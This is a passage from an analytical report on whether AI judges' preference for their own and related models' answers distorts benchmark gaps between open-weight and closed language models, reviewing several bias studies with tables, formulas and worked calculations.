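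It seems likely, then, that several leading open models have learned something from closed ones, but this doesn't show that AI judges overrate them by nearly as much as in the leakage experiments. Li and colleagues' main student models learned to chat only from a single teacher's answers. The accused developers allegedly drew on several teachers, and outsiders don't know how much of their training data consists of those teachers' text. The most detailed allegations concern Claude, and there is no obvious reason a GPT judge would favor a model trained on Claude's answers. The alleged campaigns also mainly targeted reasoning, coding and agent skills, which a program can often check without a judge.

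Anthropic says that Zhipu and Xiaomi also used Claude to judge answers during development, which is a second way a judge's preferences could enter a model. A model selected for Claude's high ratings should do well when Claude grades it later, though the leakage experiments suggest that learning from a judge's verdicts transfers less of the bias than learning from its text.

Some of the attention to distillation may be misplaced. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, calls this focus a blind spot. Lambert argues that open developers keep up largely by buying practice environments (tasks with automatic checks, used for training) at a steep discount after the leading American labs have paid full price. Lambert also suspects that the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than their American rivals do, and notes that open models are very far behind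 on a few unusual tests. If Lambert is right, popular benchmarks could understate the gap even without an AI judge.

Anthropic also alleges conduct that would hide the gap more directly. It says Moonshot silently forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and that DeepSeek did something similar to some people using its models through coding tools. An evaluator who tested either model through its developer's service during those periods could have been grading Claude without knowing it. Evaluators can avoid that risk by running the downloaded weights on their own machines.

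## The case that the choice of judge barely changes the gap

A third view holds that much of a judge's preference for its relatives is correct, while the two arguments so far treat it as an error. A strong model often votes for its own answer because that answer is better. Some of its unjustified votes come from hard questions, which it would misjudge no matter who wrote the answers. On this view, the remaining bias is too small to explain a large gap, and changing the judge sometimes leaves the ranking of models unchanged. Closed models have also led on many tests that involve no AI judge.

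### When a judge is right to prefer itself

A judge model that writes better answers than its rivals should often pick its own, so counting how often it does so doesn't measure bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used questions with checkable answers: 500 maths problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions (from MMLU) and a set of short programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven open-weight judges, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of seven other models, which ranged from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o.

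The team then looked only at questions where one of the two answers was right and the other wrong, and calculated two rates:

legitimate share = votes for its own right answers / all votes for its own answers

harmful rate = votes for its own wrong answers / all questions where only the rival was right

For Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, two of the largest judges, the legitimate share was 95% to 97% on maths and 81% to 89% on the other two tests. Models that solved more problems voted for themselves more often, but they were also more accurate judges.

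But the legitimate share depends heavily on the opponent. If a judge beats a weak rival on 95 of 100 disputed questions, voting for itself every time gives it a legitimate share of 95%. Against GPT-4o, the strongest opponent, Qwen2.5-72B's share was 87% on maths but only 45% on MMLU and 40% on MBPP+. Qwen rarely chose its own answer over GPT-4o's on those two tests (4% and 7% of questions), so the low figures are based on few votes. Still, comparisons between open models and strong closed ones matter most for the gap.

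Qwen2.5-72B's harmful rate, meaning how often it voted for itself when only the rival was right, was 86% on maths and 73% on MMLU. The maths figure is less alarming than it looks, because it is an average over seven opponents and includes rates of 100% against five of the weaker ones. A strong model seldom fails a maths problem that a weak one solves, so each of those five rates probably comes from a handful of questions. Against GPT-4o, the harmful rate was 53% on maths, 21% on MMLU and 58% on MBPP+.

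These judges also had to give a verdict without reasoning first. When Chen and colleagues let Qwen2.5-32B reason before judging, its harmful rate on maths fell from 71% to 56%. A version trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 35%.

### Mistakes that look like favouritism

Suppose a model gets 12 for a maths problem whose correct answer is 15. As a judge, it will probably get 12 again and vote for the response that gives 12. This counts as harmful self-preference if the response is its own, but it might have voted for the same answer from any other model. A judge that can't solve the problem may guess, and then it will pick its own wrong response about half the time.

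Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated such mistakes from favouritism with a control group. For each question where the judge's own answer lost to a rival's, they found another model whose answer also lost to that rival's. The judge then compared this substitute with the rival's answer, and the team subtracted one probability from the other:

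self-preference = P(vote for its own losing answer) − P(vote for the substitute)

On maths, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own losing answers an average probability of 54% and the substitutes 34%, leaving 20 points of self-preference. Llama-3.3-70B gave its own losing answers 21% and the substitutes 25%, so its apparent bias disappeared.

The team applied this baseline to the set-ups of four earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues', with 37,448 comparisons in all. It removed an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the original findings lost statistical significance.

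That average gives small judges as much weight as large ones, although few evaluators would choose a judge with 3 billion parameters. The reduction for Qwen2.5-72B was only 60% to 69%, which left 10 to 20 points on each of the three checkable tests. For Llama-3.3-70B, 23 points remained on MMLU and 9 on MBPP+. These figures come from small samples (20 to 63 questions), but four of the five would be very unlikely to arise by chance, and the evidence for the fifth is not much weaker. The effect on a model's overall score is smaller, because the extra votes arise only where its answer is worse. If its answer is worse on 40% of questions, 20 extra points on those questions add 8 points to its win rate.

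Reasoning also reduced self-preference less reliably under this baseline. Qwen2.5-14B showed no self-preference on maths when it answered immediately, but 18 points of it when it reasoned first.

Some of the substitutes came from the judge's own family, and if judges favoured those too, the subtraction would have hidden part of the bias. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis without them and got nearly the same results. That suggests family preference was weak among these judges, unless too few of the substitutes came from the judge's family to affect the results.

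However, a judge that shows no self-preference can still distort the gap through other mistakes. Suppose a closed model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and an open model answers 70, and the judge accepts every right answer and a third of the wrong ones, regardless of which model wrote them. The closed model then scores about 93 and the open model 80, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 13.

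### Gaps on tests without an AI judge

An AI judge cannot create a gap on a test that a program marks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) scored models from each period since 2022 on tests that were popular at the time, mostly ones with checkable answers. For the first period, these included school maths problems, short programming tasks and trivia. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama-2-70B, the first open model to approach the frontier, scored 39.9, a gap of 35.8 points. In the next period, DeepSeek-R1 started 12.1 points behind OpenAI's first reasoning model.

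More recent figures also show closed models ahead. The *Models* database from the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index. Closed models hold all top ten places, with scores from 158 to 166. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 153, with an uncertainty range of 149 to 160. A closed Anthropic model released the week before scored 163.

Human voters have also tended to prefer closed models. On the text leaderboard Arena (2026) published on 22 November, Gemini and Claude models held 12 of the top 15 places and Meta's Muse models held the other three.

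Closed models no longer lead on every test, though. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked first on AutomationBench-AA, in which models carry out office tasks in simulated business software and a program checks the result. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released that month, also became the first open model to lead Arena's human-voted web development leaderboard, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Cloutier and colleagues say Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, although they still prefer Fable for daily work.

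So closed models were ahead for most of this period, and AI judges didn't create their lead. It is harder to say whether judges measure the size of the lead accurately, because the tests that need a judge measure different skills from those that don't.

### How large a gap can a biased judge create?

A small bias matters only if the gap is also small. On HealthBench, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100. With that bias, a true GPT-5 lead of 20 points would be measured as 24.6, while a true deficit of 3 points would be measured as a lead of 1.6.

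The same reasoning applies to leaderboards built from pairwise comparisons. Many report Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry strengths rescaled so that a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. On this scale, GPT-4's estimated affinity for its own family in the MT-Bench re-analysis comes to about 70 points, which is uncertain but useful for comparison.

GDPval-AA is a good test of whether the choice of judge changes the gap between open and closed models. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, and a panel of AI judges compares the results in pairs. The July scores below come from Artificial Analysis' report on Kimi K3, and the November scores from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. The win rates assume the standard Elo formula.

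| Time | Closed model | Open-weight model | Gap | Implied win rate for the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026, before Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5: 1760 | GLM-5.2: 1514 | 246 | 80% |
| July 2026, with Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5: 1760 | Kimi K3: 1668 | 92 | 63% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5: 1866 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 1856 | 10 | 51% |

Scores from July and November aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis revised the test in between, but each gap comes from a single version.

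A bias of 70 points could not have produced the first gap, but it could account for most of the second and is seven times as large as the third. Each November score has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the two models are effectively tied even if the judges are unbiased. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page offers the weights for download, so the tie is between an open-weight model and the top-rated closed one. The argument that the gap was too large for judge bias to explain was sound for this test in early July, but by November a modest bias could decide which side appeared to be ahead.

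An allowance of 70 points is probably too large for a panel, since the biases of judges from different families should partly offset one another. An error of that size may also matter less when the gap is measured in time. The open models' score rose by 154 points between GLM-5.2 in June and Kimi K3 in July. At that pace, which may have been exceptional, a 70-point error would shift the date when open models reached a given level by about two weeks.

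The gap is larger on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broader score, where EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that this index mixes AI-judged tests with tests that a program marks. In October, the same model had trailed the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, by only 3 points, 55 to 58, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Newer closed models and revisions to the index may each explain part of that change.

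Kimi ties on GDPval-AA but does worse on the broader index. AI judges could be overrating it on GDPval-AA, but Kimi could just as well be better at office work than at the science and coding that make up half of the index. Comparing scores across different tests can't separate these explanations.

### From checkable answers to open-ended ones

The studies that find little bias in AI judges mostly use tasks with checkable answers, where an AI judge is least needed. Open-ended grading depends more on taste and style, which related models are most likely to share.

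Roytburg and colleagues' results tend to support this. Their baseline removed 89% of apparent self-preference on maths and coding, compared with 83% on translation, 79% on general instructions and 68% on questions that test truthfulness. When Gemma-2-9B judged its own losing answers to general instructions against Llama-3.1-8B's, about half of its apparent bias remained (22 of 43 points). MMLU is an exception, because its answers are checkable but the larger judges still favoured their own. Judges can also favour their own answers on rubric criteria that a program could check.

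Open-ended tasks also require someone to decide which answer was really worse. For general instructions, translation and truthfulness, Roytburg and colleagues used a majority vote of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Any preference that those three models share with the judge would be mistaken for quality.

This problem is most serious for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only closed judges in the study. They judged news summaries and scored their own losing summaries 18 to 23 points lower than the substitutes. This is weaker evidence against self-preference in closed judges than it looks, because GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, decided which summaries had lost. If GPT-5.2 favours the same kind of summary as GPT-4, it will have marked a GPT-4 summary as the loser only when the summary was clearly poor, while marking down some decent summaries by other models. GPT-4 would then score the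 substitutes higher even if it were biased towards its own work.

Chen and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to open-ended tasks, partly because such tasks often contain checkable parts, such as the factual claims in a persuasive essay. That seems reasonable, but the harmful preference they found would carry over too. All eleven of their judges were open-weight, and the team studied only how judges treat their own answers. They did not test a case like a closed GPT judge grading a newer GPT model against Kimi on an open-ended task.

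## How much judges favour their own family when answer quality is held fixed

If closed judges favour models from their own family more than open judges do, the common practice of using a closed judge biases comparisons towards some closed models. But if open judges do it just as much, or if the effect disappears once answer quality is taken into account, the choice between open and closed judges matters less. Researchers have tried several ways to separate favouritism from a correct preference for better answers, and have reached different conclusions about some judges.

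### Why a judge's own scores can't reveal its bias

Awuni and colleagues tested four open-weight model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One model from each family answered 194 open-ended prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements. No judge graded its own answers, so any favouritism was towards another model in its family.

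Each pair of answers is worth one point, which goes to the winner. The two answers share the point if the judge declares a tie or changes its verdict when their order changes. A judge's support for a family is the average share of the point it gives that family's answers.

The obvious test is to compare the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for the other three families. The difference is 16 points out of 100. But the four judges together also rated Qwen's answers the best, so Qwen deserved some of that lead. To see how much this matters, write the support that judge *j* gives family *c* as

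support(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *q*(*c*) + *g*(*j*, *c*)

Here *q* is how far the family's answers are above or below average, and *g* is whatever this judge adds for this family in particular. Both sum to zero across the four families, so if Qwen's *q* is +0.06, the other three average −0.02. The obvious test then gives

own family − other families = (*q* + *g*) − (−*q*/3 − *g*/3) = 4/3 × (*q* + *g*)

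and quality is still in the result. The alternative is to keep Qwen's answers and compare the judges:

own judge − other judges = (*q* + *g*) − (*q* − *g*/3) = 4/3 × *g*

Quality has dropped out, because every judge saw the same answers. Awuni and colleagues call the result the family's lift.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift, in points | Result of the obvious test |
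|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |

With the answers held fixed, all four judges favoured their own family, by 6.7 percentage points overall. The raw share of points each judge gave its own family makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi perfectly fair, but across the four families that share has a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality, so it mostly measures which family writes well. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers about half of the points, while the other judges gave the same answers 42%.

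Estimates of how much judges favour their own family depend on the analysis. Awuni and colleagues tried 72 combinations of prompts, judge sizes and ways of handling ties, and got lifts of 3.9 to 23.1 points. Without the Qwen judge, the main estimate falls to 3.7 points.

### What the lift could still hide

Comparing judges on the same answers controls for average quality, but a judge might still detect merits in its own family's answers that other judges miss. Awuni and colleagues tried to rule this out with human ratings. Three researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The team dropped one rater, whose labels barely matched the others', and the remaining two agreed on 266 pairs. Adding these human verdicts to the statistical model barely changed the family effect, which went from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds.

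The check is weaker than it sounds, because its design nearly guarantees that result. Suppose human raters preferred a Qwen answer to a Yi answer, and a Qwen judge and a Yi judge both graded the pair. The raters' verdict counts in favour of the Qwen judge's family and equally against the Yi judge's family. Averaged over the two judges, the answer from the judge's own family is exactly as good as its opponent by human standards, so the human verdict can't explain the extra support that judges give their own families. A better test would check whether the extra support went to answers that people also preferred.

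The lift judges give their own family seems closely tied to how predictable the text is to them. On average, a judge gave each token in an answer from its own family about twice the probability it gave tokens in other answers. Adding predictability to the statistical model cut the family effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but the remaining effect was still statistically significant. This doesn't prove that judges reward text for being predictable, because shared training could make a family member's text easy to predict and also lead the judge to favour the same kinds of answers.

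Position bias is a separate fault in the same data. The judges changed their verdict in 55% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Uncertainty alone would produce conflicting verdicts in at most half of pairs, because a judge that picks its favourite with probability *p* each time contradicts itself in 2*p*(1 − *p*) of cases. The Gemma judge reversed itself in 79% of pairs, so it must often have picked an answer just because it came first.

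Splitting the point in these cases keeps position bias from being counted as family preference, but it also discards any real preference the judge had. Among the pairs with stable verdicts, the lift was 21 points. The Qwen judge gave many more stable verdicts than the Gemma judge, so this figure isn't a corrected estimate.

### Eight models rank one another's medical answers

Awuni and colleagues used no closed judges, but Ansari and colleagues, at Stanford, used six, along with two open-weight Qwen judges. They used 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted to the medical AI service OpenEvidence. All eight models answered every question, and each then ranked the eight anonymous answers from best to worst.

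Like Awuni and colleagues, the team measured bias by comparing judges on the same answer. They subtracted the rank a model gave its own answer from the average rank the seven other judges gave that answer. The first two columns below follow from the paper's other figures.

| Model | Average place from the other judges | Average place from itself | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
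| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

Every judge favoured itself, by 1.22 places on average. The two Qwen models came last overall, and as judges they ranked their own answers above only 30.2% and 18.8% of the competing ones, so their bias wouldn't show in a simple count of wins.

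The number of places gained is an uneven measure of favouritism, though, because it depends on a model's starting rank and how close its competitors are. Claude Opus 5 gained only one place because the other judges already ranked it second. The Qwen models had plenty of room to rise, but their answers were so far behind the rest that a modest bonus wouldn't move them past any other model. Five of the closed models were close together in the middle, where the same bonus would move a model up several places. Even so, the two GPT judges stand out, because Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in the same middle group and gained less than one place.

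These figures are about judges and their own answers. For family preference, Ansari and colleagues report that judges placed their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes each model's verdict on itself, so it can't show whether a judge also favours its sibling. But the two published averages together can, if both are plain averages. Let *S* be the places a judge adds to its own answer and *F* the places it adds to its sibling's, both relative to judges from other families. Then

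(*S* + *F*) / 2 = 1.27

*S* − *F*/7 = 1.22

The *F*/7 appears because one of the seven "other" judges in the first measure is the sibling. Solving the two equations gives *S* = 1.4 and *F* = 1.2. On average, these judges favoured their sibling almost as much as themselves, so having a sibling grade a model's answers in its place would reduce the bias only a little.

Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on a subset of 200 questions. In a second test, where the models played doctors in simulated consultations, the average bias was about half as large, at 0.5 to 0.6 places. Qwen 3.5 122B favoured itself more in this test than either Claude model did.

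Ansari and colleagues hadn't finished their physician review, so the study shows only that each model disagreed with the others about its own answers. If GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were the second best of the eight, its judgement would be correct and the other seven judges would be wrong. Judge bias is a less likely explanation for the Qwen models' low rank, since even the Qwen judges placed them near the bottom. But these two models are much smaller than the leading open-weight models, so their rank is weak evidence about the current gap between open and closed models.

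### When a program can check the judge

Pombal and colleagues used criteria that a program can check, so they didn't have to decide whose judgement to trust. They had 12 models answer two benchmarks and then grade all the answers. IFEval has 541 prompts with simple instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench has programming problems, for which the judge must decide whether code would pass each test.

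They looked only at failures, meaning criteria that an answer didn't meet, and counted how often the judge passed them anyway:

overestimation ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means that the judge treats its own failures the same as other models' failures. On IFEval, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only those of two open-weight judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, were clearly above 1. On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5's ratio was 20.

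GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its own code failed 337 tests, and it wrongly passed 128 of them, or 38%. It wrongly passed 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, which gives the ratio of 20. But its own failures were about 6% of the tests it attempted and half a percent of the roughly 68,000 results it graded, so those 128 mistakes lowered its overall accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

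For the same reason, a huge ratio can have a small effect on scores. The last column below gives an estimate of how many points out of 100 each judge adds to its own score by being more lenient on its own failures. The estimate is the difference between the two rates multiplied by the share of tests that the model's code failed. It doesn't account for correct code that the judge wrongly rejected.

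| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated failures passed | Ratio | Points added to own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 2 |
| GPT-oss-120B (open) | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 7 |
| Qwen3-235B (open) | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | 0 |

Llama 4 Maverick has one of the lower ratios but adds the most points, because it fails far more tests and so has more failures to mark as passes. Ranking these judges by ratio would therefore misidentify which one distorts a leaderboard most.

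GPT-5 was also lenient towards its open-weight relative, GPT-oss-120B. It passed that model's failed answers about 12 times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was the best coder in the study, and GPT-oss-120B was the best open-weight one. Using GPT-5 as the judge adds about 2 points to both models' scores, so the gap between the best closed and best open model barely changes, but GPT-5's lead over Qwen3-235B grows by about 2 points.

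When Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed, GPT-5 as judge still passed its own code more than 5 times as often as Claude Sonnet's, and 12 times as often as Qwen3-235B's. So the gap isn't only due to GPT-5's rare mistakes being harder for any judge to spot. GPT-5 may be repeating the error it made when it wrote the code, but that still inflates its score.

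Replacing the single judge with a majority vote of five judges, the largest from each family, fixed part of the problem. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 20 to 4.2 for GPT-5's code and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet's. For Llama 4 Maverick's code it fell from 1.3 to 0.5, so the five judges together were stricter with Maverick's failures than with those of unrelated models. On IFEval, the majority vote made no clear difference.

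On LiveCodeBench, the errors that remained after a majority vote still benefited the strongest closed model. A majority vote removes a mistake only if most of the judges don't share it, and these judges tended to pass the same faulty code. In a comparison of about 2,500 possible committees, the judges' accuracy mattered more than the number of model families they came from.

On HealthBench, where no program can check the answers, the largest shift in a judge's own favour was 10.9 points, for Gemma 3 4B. This is partly because Gemma 3 4B is a weak judge that can't tell good answers from poor ones, since it also marked GPT-5 down by 12.5 points. Few evaluators would choose a judge that small, so GPT-5's 4.6-point bonus to itself is more relevant to current leaderboards.

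### Measuring quality without an answer key

GPT-5's HealthBench bonus is measured against a majority vote of five judges, and its size depends on that baseline. After the adjustment for leniency, GPT-5's score for itself was 2.8 points higher than Claude Sonnet's score for it, 5.0 higher than Qwen3-235B's and 12.2 higher than Gemma 3 27B's. In studies that compare a judge with "the other judges", the bonus likewise depends on which judges those are.

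*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) controlled for answer quality by using a separate panel of judges. It took the combined verdict of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the "gold judgement" and measured how far the win rate each judge gave its own answers exceeded the panel's. In one match between Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a win rate of 52.3%, while the Llama judge gave them 50.0%. Those two figures alone would suggest that at least one judge favours itself, but not which one. The panel gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so by that standard Qwen was slightly too hard on itself and Llama favoured its own answers.

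When people compared 100 pairs of answers, they agreed with the gold panel on 74, about as often as people agree with one another on such questions. But an error rate near a quarter is large compared with a bias of 2 or 3 points. The panel is better at detecting large biases, such as the 41.7 points by which Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated its own answers, than small ones, such as Qwen2.5-14B's 2.1 points.

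Chen, Wang and colleagues also tested three judges accessed as closed services. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred its own answer to Llama's in 96.6% of cases, compared with 88.0% for the panel. But the 96.6% excludes nearly half of the pairs, because Haiku changed its verdict on them when the order of the answers changed. Those pairs were probably the closest in quality, and dropping them would raise the stronger model's win rate even if the judge were fair. Chen, Wang and colleagues call for more work before drawing a conclusion.

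Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored 20 other models' answers to 100 prompts, and the team paired answers whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. They then counted how often each model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when the pair came from two other models.

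LongCat-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of the equal pairs, 31 percentage points above its baseline. DeepSeek-V3.2, also open-weight, was 23 points above its baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19% of pairs, 23 points below its baseline. These effects, in both directions, are much larger than most studies find.

These results depend heavily on the claim that the answers were equally good. The two models that scored the answers, GPT-5 and Gemini, agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.66), and the team doesn't compare LongCat's verdicts on its own answers with other judges' verdicts on the same answers. If GPT-5 and Gemini undervalue something in LongCat's answers that most judges like, LongCat will look biased for agreeing with them. The paper's figures also contain an error somewhere. They put one Qwen model's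 self-preference at 0.47 or higher in each of the three main types of task, which cover 86% of the prompts, but at 0.12 overall. No result on the remaining 14% could bring the average down that far.

### The disagreement about Llama

Awuni and colleagues found that the Llama judge favoured Llama, whereas Spiliopoulou and colleagues, who compared judges with human raters, found no family preference in Llama judges. Much of the conflict may arise because Llama's lift depends on the other judges as well as the Llama judge. It grows if the Llama judge favours Llama, but also if the Qwen, Gemma and Yi judges favour their own families, because each then supports Llama less when comparing it with a model from the judge's own family.

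If each judge is neutral between families other than its own, it is possible to separate the two. Let *s* be the points a judge adds to its own family, compared with a neutral judge. Each rival judge meets its own family in one of Llama's three pairings, so a third of its bias counts against Llama, and averaging over three rival judges divides by three again:

lift(Llama) = *s*(Llama) + [*s*(Qwen) + *s*(Gemma) + *s*(Yi)] / 9

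The other three families have equations of the same form, and solving all four gives *s* = 1.3 points for Llama, 6.0 for both Qwen and Yi, and 6.9 for Gemma. Most of Llama's 3.4-point lift would then come from bias in the other families' judges. The uncertainty range for that lift is 0.7 to 6.0, so the Llama judge itself may have no bias. On this reading, the two studies roughly agree.

Self-preference also depends on the task. Pombal and colleagues found that the same two Llama 4 judges were more lenient on their own failures in LiveCodeBench (ratios of 1.2 and 1.3) and stricter on them in HealthBench (0.8 and 0.7), so a label such as "Llama judges are unbiased" doesn't carry over from one benchmark to another. The judging format may add to the difference between studies, since Awuni and colleagues used pairwise comparisons while Spiliopoulou and colleagues had judges score each answer separately.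 On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparisons than in separate scores.

### Do closed judges favour themselves more than open ones?

Several of these studies tested both kinds of judge. The table gives the average self-preference of each kind in three of them, calculated from the figures for individual judges. The units differ from row to row.

| Study and measure | Closed judges | Open-weight judges |
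|---|---|---|
| Ansari and colleagues, medical questions: places gained | 1.5 (6 judges) | 0.5 (2 judges) |
| Ansari and colleagues, consultations: places gained | 0.7 (6 judges) | 0.4 (2 judges) |
| Pombal and colleagues, HealthBench: points added | 2.4 (3 judges) | 1.1 (9 judges) |
| Pombal and colleagues, LiveCodeBench: points added | 2.3 (3 judges) | 2.5 (9 judges) |
| Yang and colleagues, equal-quality pairs: percentage points above baseline | −3 (3 judges) | 2 (17 judges, nearly all open-weight) |

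Closed judges favour their own family more than open judges do in the first three rows, but each of these results has a weakness. The medical study has only two open judges, both from one family and both with answers too weak to gain many places. On HealthBench, the open average comes almost entirely from the tiny Gemma 3 4B, and the other eight open judges average about zero. Excluding Gemma would widen the gap between closed and open judges, but four of the nine open judges were also on the committee that defined the right answer, which hides some of their bias. When the team removed each judge's family from the committee, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.0 to 1.3 and GPT-5's from 1.5 to 1.7.

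Self-preference differs more clearly between companies than between open and closed models. GPT judges showed the largest self-preference of any closed judges in Ansari and colleagues' tests and on HealthBench. Claude judges were usually near or below the middle, and in Yang and colleagues' study Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most self-critical of the 20 models. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to set the standard of quality, so their results can't confirm or contradict the pattern for GPT.

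GPT judges don't always favour GPT models. In *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026), which tests how well AI agents keep track of a company's projects, a GPT judge scored an agent using Claude 18.2 points higher than one using a GPT model, while a Claude judge scored it 12.2 points higher. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, by contrast, the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judges each rated the accuracy of their own model's agent 0.05 to 0.06 higher than the other judge did, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two judges gave Claude's agent identical scores.

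This evidence suggests that the measured open-closed gap is most at risk of distortion when a GPT model is the only judge, another GPT model is at or near the top of the closed group, and the answers are open-ended. The likely error is then a few points out of 100. This is a narrower concern than closed judges favouring closed models in general. In the medical study, much of the GPT judges' effect was to move GPT models past other closed models, which changes the order at the top without bringing the open models any closer to it or pushing them much further away.

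## What happens to the gap when a different judge grades the same answers

When a different judge grades the same answers, any change in the gap between open and closed models must come from the judges. Researchers rarely swap judges to test that gap, but several benchmarks from 2026 publish each model's score under two or three judges, which is enough to recalculate the gap for each judge.

### ProactBench: seven models under three judges

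*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice needs that a user implies but doesn't state. In one conversation, a user asks what usually goes into a 60% design review package for a small street project. They also mention in passing that the coordinator is away this week, so the drainage markups and the notes on design clashes aren't settled. GPT-5.4 wrote the marking criteria before any tested model replied. It based them on the idea that an absent coordinator leaves the work without an owner and puts the schedule at risk.

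Qwen3.5-397B's answer recommended marking the drawings as preliminary, adding a log of known issues, and warning the client that the next stage might need extra time. It received a pass (1 point). GPT-5.5's answer recommended a coordination log listing items awaiting the coordinator's confirmation, and it received partial credit (half a point). Another judge could reasonably decide that GPT-5.5's list deals with the risk well enough to pass. If a judge moves one answer in ten from partial credit to a pass, the model's score rises by 5 points out of 100.

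GPT-5.4 also graded the main results. As a check, Claude Opus 4.7 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 re-graded seven models' answers from 50 conversations, using the same criteria. The last row compares the averages of the three closed models and the three large open ones.

| Model | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Kimi K2.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 69.2 | 63.7 | 59.8 |
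| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | 57.8 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 51.5 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open) | 62.1 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 54.3 | 56.8 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open) | 49.1 | 53.1 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open, small) | 58.7 | 53.4 | 59.1 |
| Closed lead, three against three | +4.3 | −0.2 | −3.4 |

The closed models lead under the GPT-5.4 judge, tie under the Claude judge and trail under the Kimi judge. The gap varies more between judges when comparing only the best model on each side. GPT-5.5 beats Qwen3.5-397B by 7.1 points under GPT-5.4, but loses by 0.9 under Claude and by 4.8 under Kimi. When the open average also includes the small Qwen model, the closed models lead by 3.5 points under GPT-5.4 and 1.0 under Claude, and trail by 3.2 under Kimi.

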